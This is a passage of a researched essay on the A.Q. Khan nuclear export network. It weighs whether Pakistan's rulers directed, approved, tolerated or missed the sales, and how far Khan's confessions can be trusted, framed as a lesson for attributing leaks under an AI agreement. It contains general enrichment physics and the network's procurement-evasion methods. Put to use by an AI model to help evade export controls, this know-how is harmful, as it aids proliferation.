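# Rogue scientist or state policy? The A.Q. Khan nuclear exports and how an AI agreement could assign responsibility for leaks

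## What did the Khan network sell, and who controlled Pakistan's nuclear programme?

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist. From 1976 until March 2001 he ran the state laboratory at Kahuta, later renamed Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), which enriches uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons. From the late 1980s until 2003 he and his associates also supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In February 2004 he said on television that no official had ever authorised this, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Most foreign observers doubted that a scientist with such close ties to the army could have done it alone.

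Attribution means deciding whether a person, a company, a faction or a government is responsible for an act. In Khan's case it is still disputed, although much is known about what he sold and to whom. An international agreement to stop advanced AI chips or models from leaking would face the same difficulty the first time something leaked.

### What a centrifuge does, and why the drawings are valuable

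Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope U-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is slightly heavier. Weapons usually use uranium with about 90 per cent U-235, and anything with 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by weight. Chemists first turn the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. A gas centrifuge is a thin upright cylinder that spins this gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules, which contain U-238, move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in U-235, and a pipe carries this enriched gas to the next machine.

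Each step enriches the uranium only slightly. If one step multiplied the ratio of U-235 to U-238 by 1.3, for example, reaching weapon grade would take 27 or 28 steps, because the ratio is about 0.007 in natural uranium and 9 in weapon-grade uranium, roughly 1,260 times higher. Each machine also handles very little gas, so a plant needs many machines working in parallel at every step, and thousands in total.

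The physics of gas centrifuges has been public for decades, but building them is hard because a slightly unbalanced rotor tears itself apart. The exports from Pakistan covered two models: the P-1, an older design with an aluminium rotor, and the P-2, which has a rotor of very strong steel and enriches more uranium per machine. Tested drawings spare a buyer years of failed rotors, and finished parts give the buyer's engineers something to measure and copy. With a list of suppliers, the buyer also knows which firms will sell a vacuum pump or a special lathe without asking many questions.

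Pakistan's own programme shows how much time the package could save. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of URENCO, a European enrichment consortium, where he translated classified centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan in December 1975. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box* (2004), his knowledge of the suppliers and the weakness of export controls let him build a first centrifuge plant in a few years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports Khan's later claim that Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982. His customers got a similar head start. Fitzpatrick told the US Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007) that Khan's help allowed Iran to skip many steps, and that putting the designs on computer disks had lowered the technical barriers for everyone.

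But drawings alone may not be enough. Iran told inspectors that it received plans for the P-2 but no parts, and that it then tried and failed to make its own rotor from carbon composite.

### How a buying network began to sell

Pakistan had neither the industry nor enough trained people to equip an enrichment plant, so Khan started buying abroad almost at once. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, describes the methods. Agents paid up to 50 per cent above the market price, and two or three of them might try to buy the same item so that at least one sale went through. Front companies posed as the final user. When governments restricted complete units, Pakistan bought components, and then unfinished blanks that the control lists often missed. Until at least the late 1990s its embassies, mainly in Europe, sent material home in diplomatic pouches. KRL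 also hid forbidden centrifuge parts inside long orders for junk, according to Arms Control Wonk's collection of posts, *The A.Q. Khan network*. The government authorised and paid for these purchases, though it left Khan great freedom in choosing them.

Khan's network started selling about a decade after it started buying. In a chapter of *Pakistan's Nuclear Future*, edited by Sokolski (2008), Bruno Tertrais reports that from the mid-1980s Khan was ordering more components than Pakistan's programme needed. Many of the same people worked on both buying and selling. Mohammed Farooq, the KRL official in charge of buying abroad, also handled sales. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked for a firm that sold equipment to Pakistan in the 1970s, now bought parts in Europe for Khan's customers, with help from his sons. Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, managed the export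 side from SMB Computers, a company in Dubai.

The network re-exported goods mainly through Dubai, and workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa made or supplied much of the equipment. It chose places with weak export laws, and Fitzpatrick says that in some of them it broke no law. Tertrais estimates that the network had about 50 active participants, including perhaps a dozen close to Khan.

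KRL remained a supplier too. Tertrais lists magnets, high-strength steel, vacuum pumps and balancing equipment among the goods it provided. This matters for attribution because goods from KRL had to leave a site that the Pakistani army guarded, while a part made in Malaysia and shipped through Dubai did not have to pass through Pakistan. The balance shifted after Khan realised in the late 1990s that he was being watched and spread the work out. By the time of the Libyan order, the network was offering to make the centrifuge parts, assemble them, install the machines and run them.

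The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, later established part of what each customer received. *Pakistan's Nuclear Proliferation Activities and the Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission* (Cronin, Kronstadt and Squassoni, 2005), a report for the US Congress, draws on the IAEA's findings about Libya.

| Buyer | Dates | What went | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
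| Iran | Offer in Dubai in 1987; main known deliveries 1994–95; some shipments perhaps as late as 2000 | Drawings of the P-1 and P-2; 500 used P-1 centrifuges in pieces | Tertrais |
| North Korea | Centrifuges 1997–99; other transfers until about July 2002 | "Nearly two dozen" centrifuges, P-2s among them, by Musharraf's later account | Tertrais |
| Libya | 1997 to 2002; US and allied action stopped a further cargo in October 2003 | 20 assembled P-1-type centrifuges and parts for 200 more (1997); two P-2-type machines (2000); a nuclear weapon design (2001 or 2002) | Cronin and colleagues |

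The evidence on Libya is the strongest, because Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 and disclosed its suppliers. It had also ordered 10,000 P-2 centrifuges. The evidence on North Korea is the weakest, because both governments still denied any nuclear transfer in 2005 and the figure of nearly two dozen centrifuges comes from Musharraf's memoirs. For Iran, the starting date is disputed. Iran told the IAEA that its centrifuge programme began in 1987, and an IAEA official confirmed in 2005 that the network had made an offer in 1987. A Pakistani general who briefed journalists in 2004 reportedly said cooperation began in 1989. The date matters because Pakistan changed rulers between 1987 and 1989.

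An Iraqi intelligence note of October 1990 recorded that Khan was also ready to help Iraq enrich uranium and build a bomb. The Iraqis suspected a trap, and the offer came to nothing.

### Who stood above Khan

Feroz Khan (2012), who shares A.Q. Khan's surname, gives a detailed insider's account of the chain of command in his book *Pakistan*. According to the Arms Control Association, he is a retired army brigadier who led the arms control work of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that has managed the nuclear programme since the end of 1998.

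Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto started the weapons programme in 1972 and kept the army out of its decisions. He set up a committee of ministers, civil servants and scientists to find money and clear obstacles to purchases. The committee had no official name, to keep it secret, and Bhutto's military secretary, Major General Imtiaz Ali, coordinated it. In the summer of 1976 Bhutto took the centrifuge project away from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that had run it, and gave it to A.Q. Khan. He promised Khan open-ended funding and direct access to the prime minister. Until then, only the commission's chairman had such access.

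General Zia-ul-Haq overthrew Bhutto in July 1977. He made the nuclear decisions himself, and his chief of staff's office took over coordination. A board under the senior civil servant Ghulam Ishaq Khan also supervised A.Q. Khan's laboratory, but A.Q. Khan was himself a member. Zia ordered the army to defend Kahuta and told the intelligence agencies to look out for an "insider threat", meaning a foreign agent who might sabotage the plant or help someone attack it. Feroz Khan does not mention anyone who was responsible for checking what A.Q. Khan, the laboratory's director, sent abroad.

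Zia died in a plane crash in August 1988, and for the next eleven years the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power. Pakistanis called them the "troika". At first President Ghulam Ishaq Khan had final authority over nuclear matters, and the army chief coordinated them for him. Benazir Bhutto, the first elected prime minister of this period, said the other two never kept her fully informed. General Mirza Aslam Beg, then army chief, says she had a detailed briefing soon after taking office. In July 1993 a later army chief, General Abdul Waheed, made the president and the prime minister resign. The departing president did not trust the interim government with the nuclear files, so he handed them to army headquarters.

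The table below lists Pakistan's changes of ruler alongside the exports, much as Sokolski does in his introduction to the 2008 volume. It leaves out the short interim governments.

| Period | Who ruled | Who ran the nuclear programme | Exports in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1977 – August 1988 | General Zia, as president and army chief | Zia and his chief of staff, with a supervisory board | Offer to Iran |
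| August 1988 – July 1993 | President Ghulam Ishaq Khan; prime ministers Benazir Bhutto (1988–90) and Nawaz Sharif (1990–93); army chiefs Beg (to 1991), Asif Nawaz (to January 1993) and Waheed | The president, with the army chief coordinating | More dealings with Iran; offer to Iraq |
| July 1993 – December 1998 | Prime ministers Benazir Bhutto (1993–96) and Sharif (from 1997); army chiefs Waheed (to 1996), Jehangir Karamat (to October 1998) and Musharraf | A directorate at army headquarters | Main deliveries to Iran; first centrifuges to North Korea and Libya |
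| December 1998 – October 1999 | Prime Minister Sharif; army chief Musharraf | Strategic Plans Division | More centrifuges to North Korea |
| From October 1999 | Musharraf, as head of government and army chief | Strategic Plans Division, from February 2000 as secretariat of the National Command Authority | Further shipments to Libya; last transfers to North Korea |

The exports continued through Zia's death, several dismissed governments and a coup, so no single ruler was in office for all of them. That continuity could point to Khan, who headed KRL for nearly the whole period, or equally to the army, the one institution that stayed strong throughout.

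A.Q. Khan always had superiors on paper, but how much control they had in practice is less clear. Feroz Khan writes that after 1993 the army coordinated the programme but had no legal power to override the scientists, who could go directly to the president, the prime minister or the army chief. He believes that A.Q. Khan played the three off against one another and ran his illicit trade independently. Kampani reports in *Nuclear Watch—Pakistan* that, according to informed Pakistanis, the laboratories answered to the military only in name until the tests of May 1998. One aide to Musharraf said that A.Q. Khan had "a completely blank check" at KRL.

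This account is plausible, but it comes mostly from people close to the Pakistani state, and it suits the army because it places the fault in a muddle that the army later cleared up. Cronin and colleagues point out that military personnel kept tight security around the main nuclear sites, and conclude that Khan needed some cooperation from them. According to the Arms Control Association, Pakistan's export rules also explicitly exempted agencies of the defence ministry, which left a legal gap for a weapons laboratory under military leadership.

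### Four degrees of state involvement

Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thinks Khan was both an official and a private trader, to a degree that varied by deal. In his view, Pakistan's complicity "ranged along a spectrum". At one end, Khan's purchases for Pakistan were fully authorised. At the other, the sales to Libya were almost entirely private. Most of the evidence fits one of four points on that spectrum.

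A transfer is *directed* when the government orders it, as when a president tells the laboratory to send centrifuges to a foreign state in exchange for missiles. It is *approved* when some officials agree to it without any government decision, as when an army chief privately tells the director to go ahead and the prime minister never hears of it. It is *tolerated* when officials know of it and do not stop it, as when an intelligence officer reports unexplained crates on a flight abroad and his superiors do nothing about it. It is *undetected* when no official knows of it, as when the director has parts made in a foreign factory and shipped from a foreign port.

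Directed exports are hard to distinguish from approved ones in Pakistan because the distinction depends on who counted as the government. Under Zia, one man's decision would have been the government's decision. Between 1988 and 1999, an army chief's private consent might have been effectively state policy, or it might have been one faction acting without the others' knowledge. The goods themselves do not help much, because a P-1 rotor from Kahuta would have come from the same place under all four degrees.

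Who controlled the programme affects who should face penalties. US law allowed Washington to cut off aid to a state that supplied nuclear weapons technology, but it offered few ways to punish an individual beyond barring him from government contracts. Pakistan was due to receive about $3 billion in American aid over five years, which a finding against the state could have put at risk. The Arms Control Association warned that blaming individuals was a common way to avoid such penalties.

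Who controlled the exports also affects how far a promise from Pakistan can be trusted. Zia in 1984 and Ghulam Ishaq Khan in 1990 gave the United States written assurances about Pakistan's nuclear conduct, and Zia had secretly promised not to pass nuclear know-how to any other state. If Pakistan's rulers directed the exports, they broke their word, and a new promise from the same people would deserve little trust. If they knew nothing about the exports, the promise may have been sincere, but they had no means of keeping it.

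The two explanations also call for different remedies. If the scientists acted alone, Kampani argues, Pakistan needed stricter export rules, better vetting of staff and an end to scientists' personal control of the laboratories. None of that would stop a government that wanted to export. Pakistan chose to put the laboratories firmly under the army, through the Strategic Plans Division and the National Command Authority. That reform makes sense if the problem was an unsupervised scientist, but if army chiefs had approved some of the sales, it gave control of the laboratories to the institution that had let the technology out.

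## What did Khan confess to, and how far can his statements be trusted?

Khan is the main witness on whether Pakistan's generals approved the sales, and he contradicted himself. Between December 2003 and July 2008 he gave accounts to his wife, investigators, television viewers and reporters. His confession of 4 February 2004 is the best known and the least specific. The table compares his accounts with a report that Fox News published in 2011 and attributed to the ISI.

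| Account | Intended for | Position on authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, 10 December 2003 | His wife, and through her the press | Iran: General Imtiaz Ali asked, "probably" with the blessing of Benazir Bhutto and General Beg. North Korea: General Karamat asked. Libya: no name |
| Signed statement, described by officials on 1 February 2004 | Investigators | None, according to the officials |
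| Television text, 4 February 2004 | The Pakistani public | None "by the government" |
| Long written statement, early 2004, published 2011 | Investigators | Iran: Beg pressed for it, Imtiaz gave the instruction, Bhutto "must have" cleared it. North Korea: Karamat agreed. Libya: Bhutto, on a friend's word |
| Report attributed to the ISI, undated, published 2011 | Reportedly Western intelligence agencies | Iran: Imtiaz. Libya: no name. North Korea: left out |
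| Interviews, May and June 2008 | Pakistani and foreign press | He took part in no "unauthorised deal" |
| Interviews, July 2008 | Pakistani and foreign press | North Korea: the army knew, and Musharraf "must have" consented |

### A letter meant for journalists

Before his house arrest, Khan wrote four hurried pages to his Dutch wife, Henny, telling her what to do if the government moved against him. He wrote that General Imtiaz, who had been Benazir Bhutto's defence adviser, had asked him and a colleague to give the Iranians drawings and some components. He also wrote that General Karamat had taken $3 million from the North Koreans through him and asked him to supply drawings and machines. He mentioned only a sale of conventional weapons to Libya, though later in the letter he counted Libya among the countries where "they" had used him for dirty work.

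Khan meant outsiders to read this. He told his wife to give the details to Simon Henderson, a British journalist who had followed Pakistan's nuclear programme since the late 1970s, and to have a Dutch associate find a newspaper reporter. He added that proof was hidden somewhere safe. Joshua Pollack, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Media, Generals, & Passion of AQ Khan* (2010), suggests that if Khan had partners and expected them to betray him, he would want to betray them too.

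Henderson got a copy of the letter in 2007, and the Sunday Times printed it in facsimile two years later. The Hindu adds that Dutch police reportedly seized another copy in 2004, when they raided the home of one of Khan's brothers in Amsterdam. If that is right, Khan was already naming Imtiaz, Beg, Bhutto and Karamat before he was put under guard, and did not write the letter years later to support his retraction.

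It is unclear whether Khan named them truthfully. He qualified his claim about Bhutto and Beg with "probably", so it was a guess. He also wrote that his side had no direct contact with the Iranians and never received anybody from Iran, yet he told investigators soon afterwards that he had met Iranian scientists at a guesthouse in Karachi in 1994 or 1995.

### The confession on television

On 1 February 2004, Pakistani officials described a confession by Khan to journalists, who could not read it themselves. According to *Dr Khan 'admits' he transferred N-technology* (2004), a report in Dawn, Pakistan's main English-language newspaper, Khan had signed a 12-page document admitting transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He had resisted at first but gave way over four two-hour sessions.

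Officials' descriptions of the document did not match. AsiaNews' *Nuclear program founder confesses sales of technology secrets* (2004) cites an anonymous official who spoke of an 11-page letter, of transfers between 1986 and 1993, and of "greed and personal ambition". The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani Scientist Admits to Selling Secrets* cites officials who dated the transfers to 1991–97 and said Khan mainly wanted to help other Muslim countries, a motive that does not explain the transfers to North Korea. Dawn's sources said both that officials had concluded he sold the secrets for personal gain and that he had not done it for money.

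The officials consistently said that the military had been unaware of the exports, which was the point that mattered most to the army. One official told RFE/RL (2004) that a security lapse had let the transfers happen. They presented the exports as what this report calls "undetected".

Just before the broadcast, The Washington Post's *Musharraf Named in Nuclear Probe* (2004) reported a different version, in which Khan had told investigators that three army chiefs, including Musharraf, knew of and approved his help to North Korea. Rediff, an Indian news site, identifies the Post's source as a senior Pakistani investigator. On 3 February the Islamist politician Qazi Hussain Ahmed said that Khan had telephoned him, denied confessing, and claimed that top officers had full knowledge of the transfers.

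The next day state television showed Khan asking Musharraf for forgiveness and then reading a statement in English (Los Angeles Times, *Pakistan Broadcasts Scientist's Confession*). The statement, archived online as *AQ Khan's Televised Appology* [sic], named no country, buyer, equipment or price. In it, Khan said that many of the reported activities had occurred "at my behest" and that his subordinates had followed his instructions in good faith. He asked Pakistanis to stop speculating about the matter.

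Khan's denial was also narrower than it sounded. He said there had been "never ever any kind of authorisation for these activities by the government". Taken literally, this rules out exports that the government directed, but not exports that officers approved or tolerated.

Khan's broadcast confession carries less weight than most because he was confined to his house and had something to gain by taking the blame. The Pakistani defence analyst Ayesha Siddiqa-Agha told the Los Angeles Times at the time that she saw a compromise to limit the consequences for him and for any officers who had approved his actions. The broadcast is still reasonable evidence that Khan gave the orders inside KRL, since he conceded as much elsewhere. But his account of what his superiors knew only repeated the position that Musharraf's government was already taking in public.

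### The statement written for investigators

The long statement that Fox News published in 2011 reads quite differently. Khan addressed it to his questioners, with phrases such as "as you mentioned", and began by describing his own services to Pakistan. He named the people above him at nearly every step.

It is unclear whether this is the document that officials described on 1 February. Fox counted 13 pages and Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control scholar who founded Arms Control Wonk, counted 11, so the length hardly settles the question. Fox says the statement came from the ISI's questioning in early 2004. Lewis's *Leaks and Motives of AQ Khan* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) dates it to March, which would put it after the broadcast. Khan's accusations against two army chiefs also fit badly with the briefing, where officials said the army knew nothing. Either the officials left out the accusations,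 or Khan wrote more than one statement.

On Iran, Khan wrote that Beg had promised nuclear weapons and technology in return for money, and that Imtiaz, under pressure from Beg, told him to pack up parts of two discarded P-1 machines with two sets of drawings. His account of North Korea had changed since the letter, in which he said Karamat had asked him to supply the machines. In the statement, he said the North Koreans asked for enrichment technology and Karamat agreed after Khan told him of the request. The change matters a good deal for attribution because the army chief was no longer giving an order but approving someone else's proposal.

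Khan added two paragraphs below his signature, apparently to strengthen his case. He now wrote that he had insisted on a go-ahead from the government after Beg approached him in early 1989. When Imtiaz told him to proceed, Khan wrote, he "knew" that Imtiaz "must have obtained clearance from the Prime Minister". On Libya, he wrote that Dr Niazi, a friend of the Bhutto family, had told him that the prime minister had given clearance, "upon which I took the necessary action".

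That last phrase contradicts the main text, in which Khan did almost nothing for Libya except listen, give general advice and watch the suppliers deal with their customer. The addition also shows how thin his evidence against Bhutto is. He never claimed in the statement that she had spoken to him about a nuclear transfer. He inferred her consent in one case and was told of it by Niazi in the other, and by 2004 both Imtiaz and Niazi were dead. His evidence against Karamat is better, because he described conversations he had taken part in. Karamat, who was alive to respond, told Fox News that the accusation was "a malicious fabrication".

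### Is the "ISI report" really the ISI's?

Fox News obtained all three documents from Henderson, including the report it attributes to the ISI. Unnamed sources told Fox that Pakistan had circulated this report to Western intelligence agencies after refusing to make Khan available for questioning. The text Fox published has no date, author or reference number, so the attribution depends on Henderson and those sources.

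The account begins like an investigation report. It describes the detention of the KRL officials responsible for security, maintenance, design and the uranium gas records, and says that the heads of the ISI and the Strategic Plans Division questioned Khan three times. Several of its twelve numbered findings are excuses: that embargoes forced Pakistan to buy in secret, that the drawings and parts sent to Iran were too few even for a small pilot plant, and that reports of uranium traces in Iran were probably untrue. The account cites no witness or document for any finding and doesn't give the number of parts sent.

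Much of the reasoning, and some of the phrasing, matches Khan's own statement.

| Point | Report attributed to the ISI | Khan's long statement |
|---|---|---|
| Why Pakistan helped | "to maintain friendly relations between the concerned country and us" | "to maintain friendly relations between them and us" |
| What it expected | "It was never seriously believed this would lead to anything" | "At no time did I seriously believe that they were capable" |
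| What Beg hoped for | "in lieu of financial assistance promised to him" | "in lieu of 10 years of our defence budget" |

Both texts also hyphenate "infra-structure", and both write "Farooq (Sri Lanka)" to tell the Dubai middleman from the KRL official of the same name.

Khan could have drafted the report himself, but an officer could equally have compiled it from Khan's written answers, which would explain the shared wording without any deceit. Some of the contents suggest an officer compiled it, because they hurt Khan. According to the report, Iran and Libya each paid the middleman Farooq $5 million, and part of the money went into an account under a false name that Khan could eventually operate. The report also says that drawings of the nuclear device were in the Dubai flat where the network kept its papers. Khan admitted none of this in his statement. But the report softens its account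 of the payments by noting that some of the money went to Khan's charitable projects.

Most likely, someone in the Pakistani government wrote the report from Khan's answers and kept his excuses because they also suited the state. Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011), finds the report's omissions revealing. It leaves out China and North Korea, and it was over North Korea that Khan accused an army chief of taking money. For Iran, the report attributes the approval to Imtiaz, who was dead and had served a civilian prime minister. It calls this his "decision/approval/directive", which blurs the difference between ordering a transfer and consenting to one.

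The report therefore cannot serve as an independent source for Imtiaz's role, since it may simply repeat Khan's own account. If it is genuine, it would still mean that Pakistan privately told foreign agencies that a senior official had approved help to Iran, while telling the public that no one had.

Khan chose which papers to hand over, and he gave them to Henderson, a journalist he expected to be sympathetic. Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* (2010), write that others had questioned Henderson's objectivity since the early 1990s, when he was seeking Khan's cooperation for a biography. Around the start of the affair, Henderson wrote that there was evidence Khan was "being set up" and was innocent over Iran. He later told the Associated Press, according to Newser's *Pakistan's Nuke Founder*, that Khan gave him papers to show that Khan had not been a rogue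 operator. None of this suggests that Henderson altered anything, and by releasing the texts he let critics test them.

### The retraction and what followed

Musharraf's allies lost the general election of February 2008, and the new government loosened the restrictions on Khan. On 29 May he told Dawn's television channel that someone had given him the confession to read and that reading it had been a mistake. He said he should have used his own words "and changed things". He added that politicians close to the government had assured him he would be a free man.

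Khan used stronger language in a Guardian interview, saying the confession was "not of my own free will", according to Gulf News' *Pakistan scientist Khan says nuclear confession was forced*. Yet in the transcript that Dawn printed the next day, he said he had not been scared and had confessed in the national interest, after friends visited him often and urged him to get it over with. The transcript suggests persuasion and a promise more than a threat. He was consistent on the two central facts, that he read a prepared text and that he expected freedom in return. Reporters who watched him read from an English script in 2004 support the first.

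Khan was much less consistent about what had happened. Arms Control Wonk's *Swiss Shred Tinner Docs; Khan Talks* (2008) reports that he told Kyodo, a Japanese news agency, that Western suppliers had all the information and sold it to anyone who could pay. In early June he said that he had given Iran and Libya only "very small advice" on where to buy, according to Dawn's *Dr Khan says European businesses provided N-technology to Iran, Libya*. That same week he told Rondeaux (2008), in *Father of Pakistan's Bomb Insists Government Officials Had Role in Proliferation*, "I did whatever my government wanted me to do." He would hardly have needed the excuse of government orders if he had only recommended a few suppliers.

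In July 2008 Khan went further, telling the Associated Press that the army had "complete knowledge" of a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000 and that the shipment "must have gone with his consent", meaning Musharraf's. Dawn reports that he told its television channel later the same day that Musharraf had already revealed the secret in his memoirs. But in his long statement of 2004, Khan had written that Musharraf, as army chief, ordered the North Koreans home, and that KRL had no contact with them after that. Musharraf ruled Pakistan and would decide Khan's fate when Khan wrote that statement, but was losing power by July 2008.

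Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, Pakistan's top nuclear official and head of the Strategic Plans Division, replied within a day. According to Agence France-Presse, he denied that the army or Musharraf had known, but confirmed that Khan's network sent about a dozen centrifuges to North Korea in 2000. He offered to prove his case only behind closed doors, so the public could not check who had known about the shipment.

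Khan also disowned his own written statements when it suited him. In March 2010 the Washington Post published a story on Iran based largely on a long statement it had verified as his. Albright and Brannan note that Khan told reporters the story was a "pack of lies".

### Which of his claims can be checked?

Lewis checked one of Khan's claims against Russian plutonium production figures. Khan wrote that, according to the superior of North Korea's representative in Pakistan, Russia had given North Korea 200 kg of plutonium and some weapon designs in the mid-1950s. That is enough plutonium for about 25 bombs by the IAEA's standard measure. Russia produced 349 kg in 1955, or about 304 kg after processing losses of around 13 per cent, so 200 kg would have been two-thirds of that year's output. Even in 1959, when production had reached 1,210 kg, it would have been nearly a fifth. Lewis adds that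 histories based on Soviet and Hungarian archives contain no hint of such a transfer.

He concludes that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame. The claim helped Khan, because centrifuges would matter less to a country that already had the bomb. But Khan was repeating what a North Korean official had told him, and the official had reason to exaggerate while bargaining for technology. The error shows that Khan repeated a convenient story without checking it, not that he invented it.

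His dates are also unreliable. He placed the Iranian revolution in 1985, six years late, in a passage explaining why Pakistanis sympathised with Iran. The error matters because the date when the help to Iran began is also disputed. Khan put it in 1989 or later, under Beg and Bhutto. Albright and Brannan suspect that he played down the IAEA's date of 1987 because he was heavily involved. His error about the revolution makes it a little more plausible that he was honestly confused, but it is also a reason not to accept the later date on his word alone.

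His account of the missing records is more damaging. The investigators had evidently asked him about the destruction of papers and gate passes, the slips that record what leaves a guarded site. He replied that he had only advised people to keep no papers that could "implicate Pakistan" in transfers to North Korea. Khan presented this as patriotism, but it was also an admission that he had discouraged keeping records that could have shown who let the crates out. The lack of a written approval or objection from the army is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

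The published papers are also incomplete. In *Where Are The Rest of Khan's Docs?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Lewis compared them with the Washington Post's earlier stories and found that several of the Post's quotations are not in the Fox texts. He infers that Henderson had shown the Post at least three more documents: a five-page summary of dealings with China, an account of Iran written for Henderson, and another official Pakistani paper.

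Some of the missing material concerns the army. In December 2009 the Post reported that Khan had named Kidwai among the officers who approved his help to North Korea. Kidwai's name is not in the statement that Fox published. He led the division whose head had helped to interrogate Khan, so the accusation would have implicated one of the offices investigating him. Without the document, nobody can tell how Khan worded the claim, or whether he said he had spoken to Kidwai or only assumed his consent.

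Other claims have grown or changed in second-hand reports. 38 North's *How A.Q. Khan Helped Distort America's DPRK Policy* (2010) describes the Post's report that North Korean officials showed Khan three disassembled nuclear weapons in 1999. The statement Fox published mentions one "perfect nuclear weapon" and gives no date. The National's *Pakistan's 'father of the atomic bomb' criticised military in a letter* reported that, according to the letter, Bhutto had asked Khan to help North Korea, but the full text mentions her only in connection with Iran.

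### Where he spoke against himself

Most of what Khan wrote supported one of three defenses: someone senior had approved the exports, the goods were junk, or the buyers were too backward to use them. The admissions he could have left out deserve more trust. In the long statement he conceded that his laboratory gave North Korea 20 P-1 machines, four P-2s, a flowmeter and a few kilograms of depleted UF6. The total of 24 machines is close to the "nearly two dozen" in Musharraf's memoirs, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musharraf's government had questioned Khan and Musharraf may have taken the figure from Khan's answers.

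Khan also admitted to a second delivery to Iran. He wrote that about ten years earlier, his associate Tahir had asked KRL's Farooq for more P-1 components, and 200 sets of small parts were sent. "I allowed it", he explained, because Imtiaz and the government had sanctioned such help before. He did not claim that anyone had approved this one. Even if his account of Imtiaz's role is true, Khan was by then treating an old permission as a standing one and deciding for himself how to use it. He probably understated the scale, since Tertrais counts 500 dismantled centrifuges.

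Khan also gave Henderson a letter to back up his claim that generals took bribes. North Korea's chief arms trader had apparently sent it to Khan in 1998. An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thinks the letter is genuine, partly because it harms Khan's case. Its writer treats Khan as the person mainly responsible for the centrifuge shipments and complains that the ISI was obstructing the trade.

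The most useful evidence may be the diary Khan kept in English from 1976, before he had anything to answer for. Henderson read electronic copies after promising to publish nothing until Khan was dead. His article in The Hill, *What AQ Khan's diaries tell about Pakistan's drive for a nuclear bomb*, appeared days after Khan's death in October 2021. Henderson concludes that Khan sometimes had authorisation and sometimes did not, and that when he lacked it the military usually knew and let him carry on. This is a notable concession from the journalist Khan had trusted to clear his name. Henderson quotes only a few entries, all from 1980, years before the known sales. One records President Zia telling Khan to be careful with the centrifuge drawings because they were Pakistan's "only asset". Khan asked for the diaries to go to a university after his death so that researchers could read the rest.

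## Why was Khan pardoned and kept from foreign investigators?

Khan lived for more than seventeen years after his confession, and Pakistan never let a foreign investigator question him in that time. The refusal looks like a cover-up and may have been one, but a government that had known nothing about the exports would have had several of the same reasons to keep him from foreign investigators.

### From the first detentions to the pardon

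In September 2003 CIA director George Tenet met Musharraf in New York and showed him drawings of a Pakistani centrifuge, a meeting both men later described in their memoirs. Musharraf wrote that the drawings carried part numbers, dates and signatures, which made them hard to dismiss. American officials raised the matter again in Islamabad in October. The IAEA also gave Pakistan evidence linking Iran's programme to Pakistan. *Pakistan's President pardons disgraced scientist* (2004), a China Daily compilation of news agency reports, says this evidence started the investigation.

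In late November, Pakistani security agencies began detaining KRL scientists and officers, with Mohammed Farooq among the first. The government admitted little in public. In December a spokesman said individuals might have helped Iran, and on 6 January the information minister called the idea of transfers to Libya "total madness", according to the Arms Control Association. The association says Libya's disclosures forced the investigation, but the first detentions came before Libya renounced its programme on 19 December. The disclosures more likely explain why Pakistan could not limit the investigation to Khan's subordinates.

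On 31 January the government dismissed Khan as adviser to the prime minister, the post he had held since leaving KRL. On 5 February, the day after Khan's broadcast, Musharraf, in uniform, announced that he had accepted a cabinet recommendation to pardon him. He said Khan had ordered and supervised all the exports and that "No government official or military man was involved." He also said two former army chiefs, Beg and Karamat, had been questioned and cleared. Eleven people, including three officers, were still in detention.

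### The terms of the pardon

The pardon first appeared complete. Kronstadt's chronology for the US Congress dated 5 February recorded a "full pardon" for all Khan's activities related to sharing nuclear technology. But four days later the Foreign Office spokesman, Masood Khan, said the pardon was "specific to the charges made so far" (Varma 2004, *Pardon to A Q Khan conditional*). According to Dawn, he added that investigations were continuing and that the pardon would not cover anything further they proved.

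Accounts of the pardon's conditions differ. The Washington Times (2004) reported that clemency depended on an end to all leaks of nuclear information, and that Musharraf had told Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, that it was "a conditional amnesty". The spokesman told a British newspaper that Khan also had to keep cooperating with the investigation. A Pakistani newspaper, The News, quoted an official who said Khan had promised not to reveal details in future. Khan could have met all three conditions by talking only to Pakistani investigators.

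No court had charged Khan, so the "charges" were accusations from the government's own investigators. Officials had not published his signed statement, so outsiders could not tell exactly which transfers he had admitted and therefore which ones the pardon covered.

These terms gave Khan a reason to say no more. A prosecutor who wants a full account usually offers immunity for whatever the witness discloses. Khan had protection only for what he had already disclosed, so naming another buyer or shipment could have exposed him to prosecution. The government could argue that the same threat kept him cooperative, but it is unclear how strong the threat was. In September 2004 Pakistan's parliament passed an export control law with penalties of up to 14 years in prison. However, NTI, an American group that tracks nuclear proliferation, reports that the foreign minister indicated the law would not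 apply to past acts.

Musharraf also let Khan keep his fortune. In an interview reported by The Washington Times, he said there had been good reason, before the 1998 nuclear tests, not to ask where the money came from: "We wanted the bomb". He was conceding that the state had noticed Khan's suspicious wealth and chosen not to investigate. This doesn't show that the state tolerated the exports, because Khan could have got rich by skimming money from Pakistan's own purchases, but it does make it harder to believe that nobody had any warning.

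### Motives that innocent and guilty governments share

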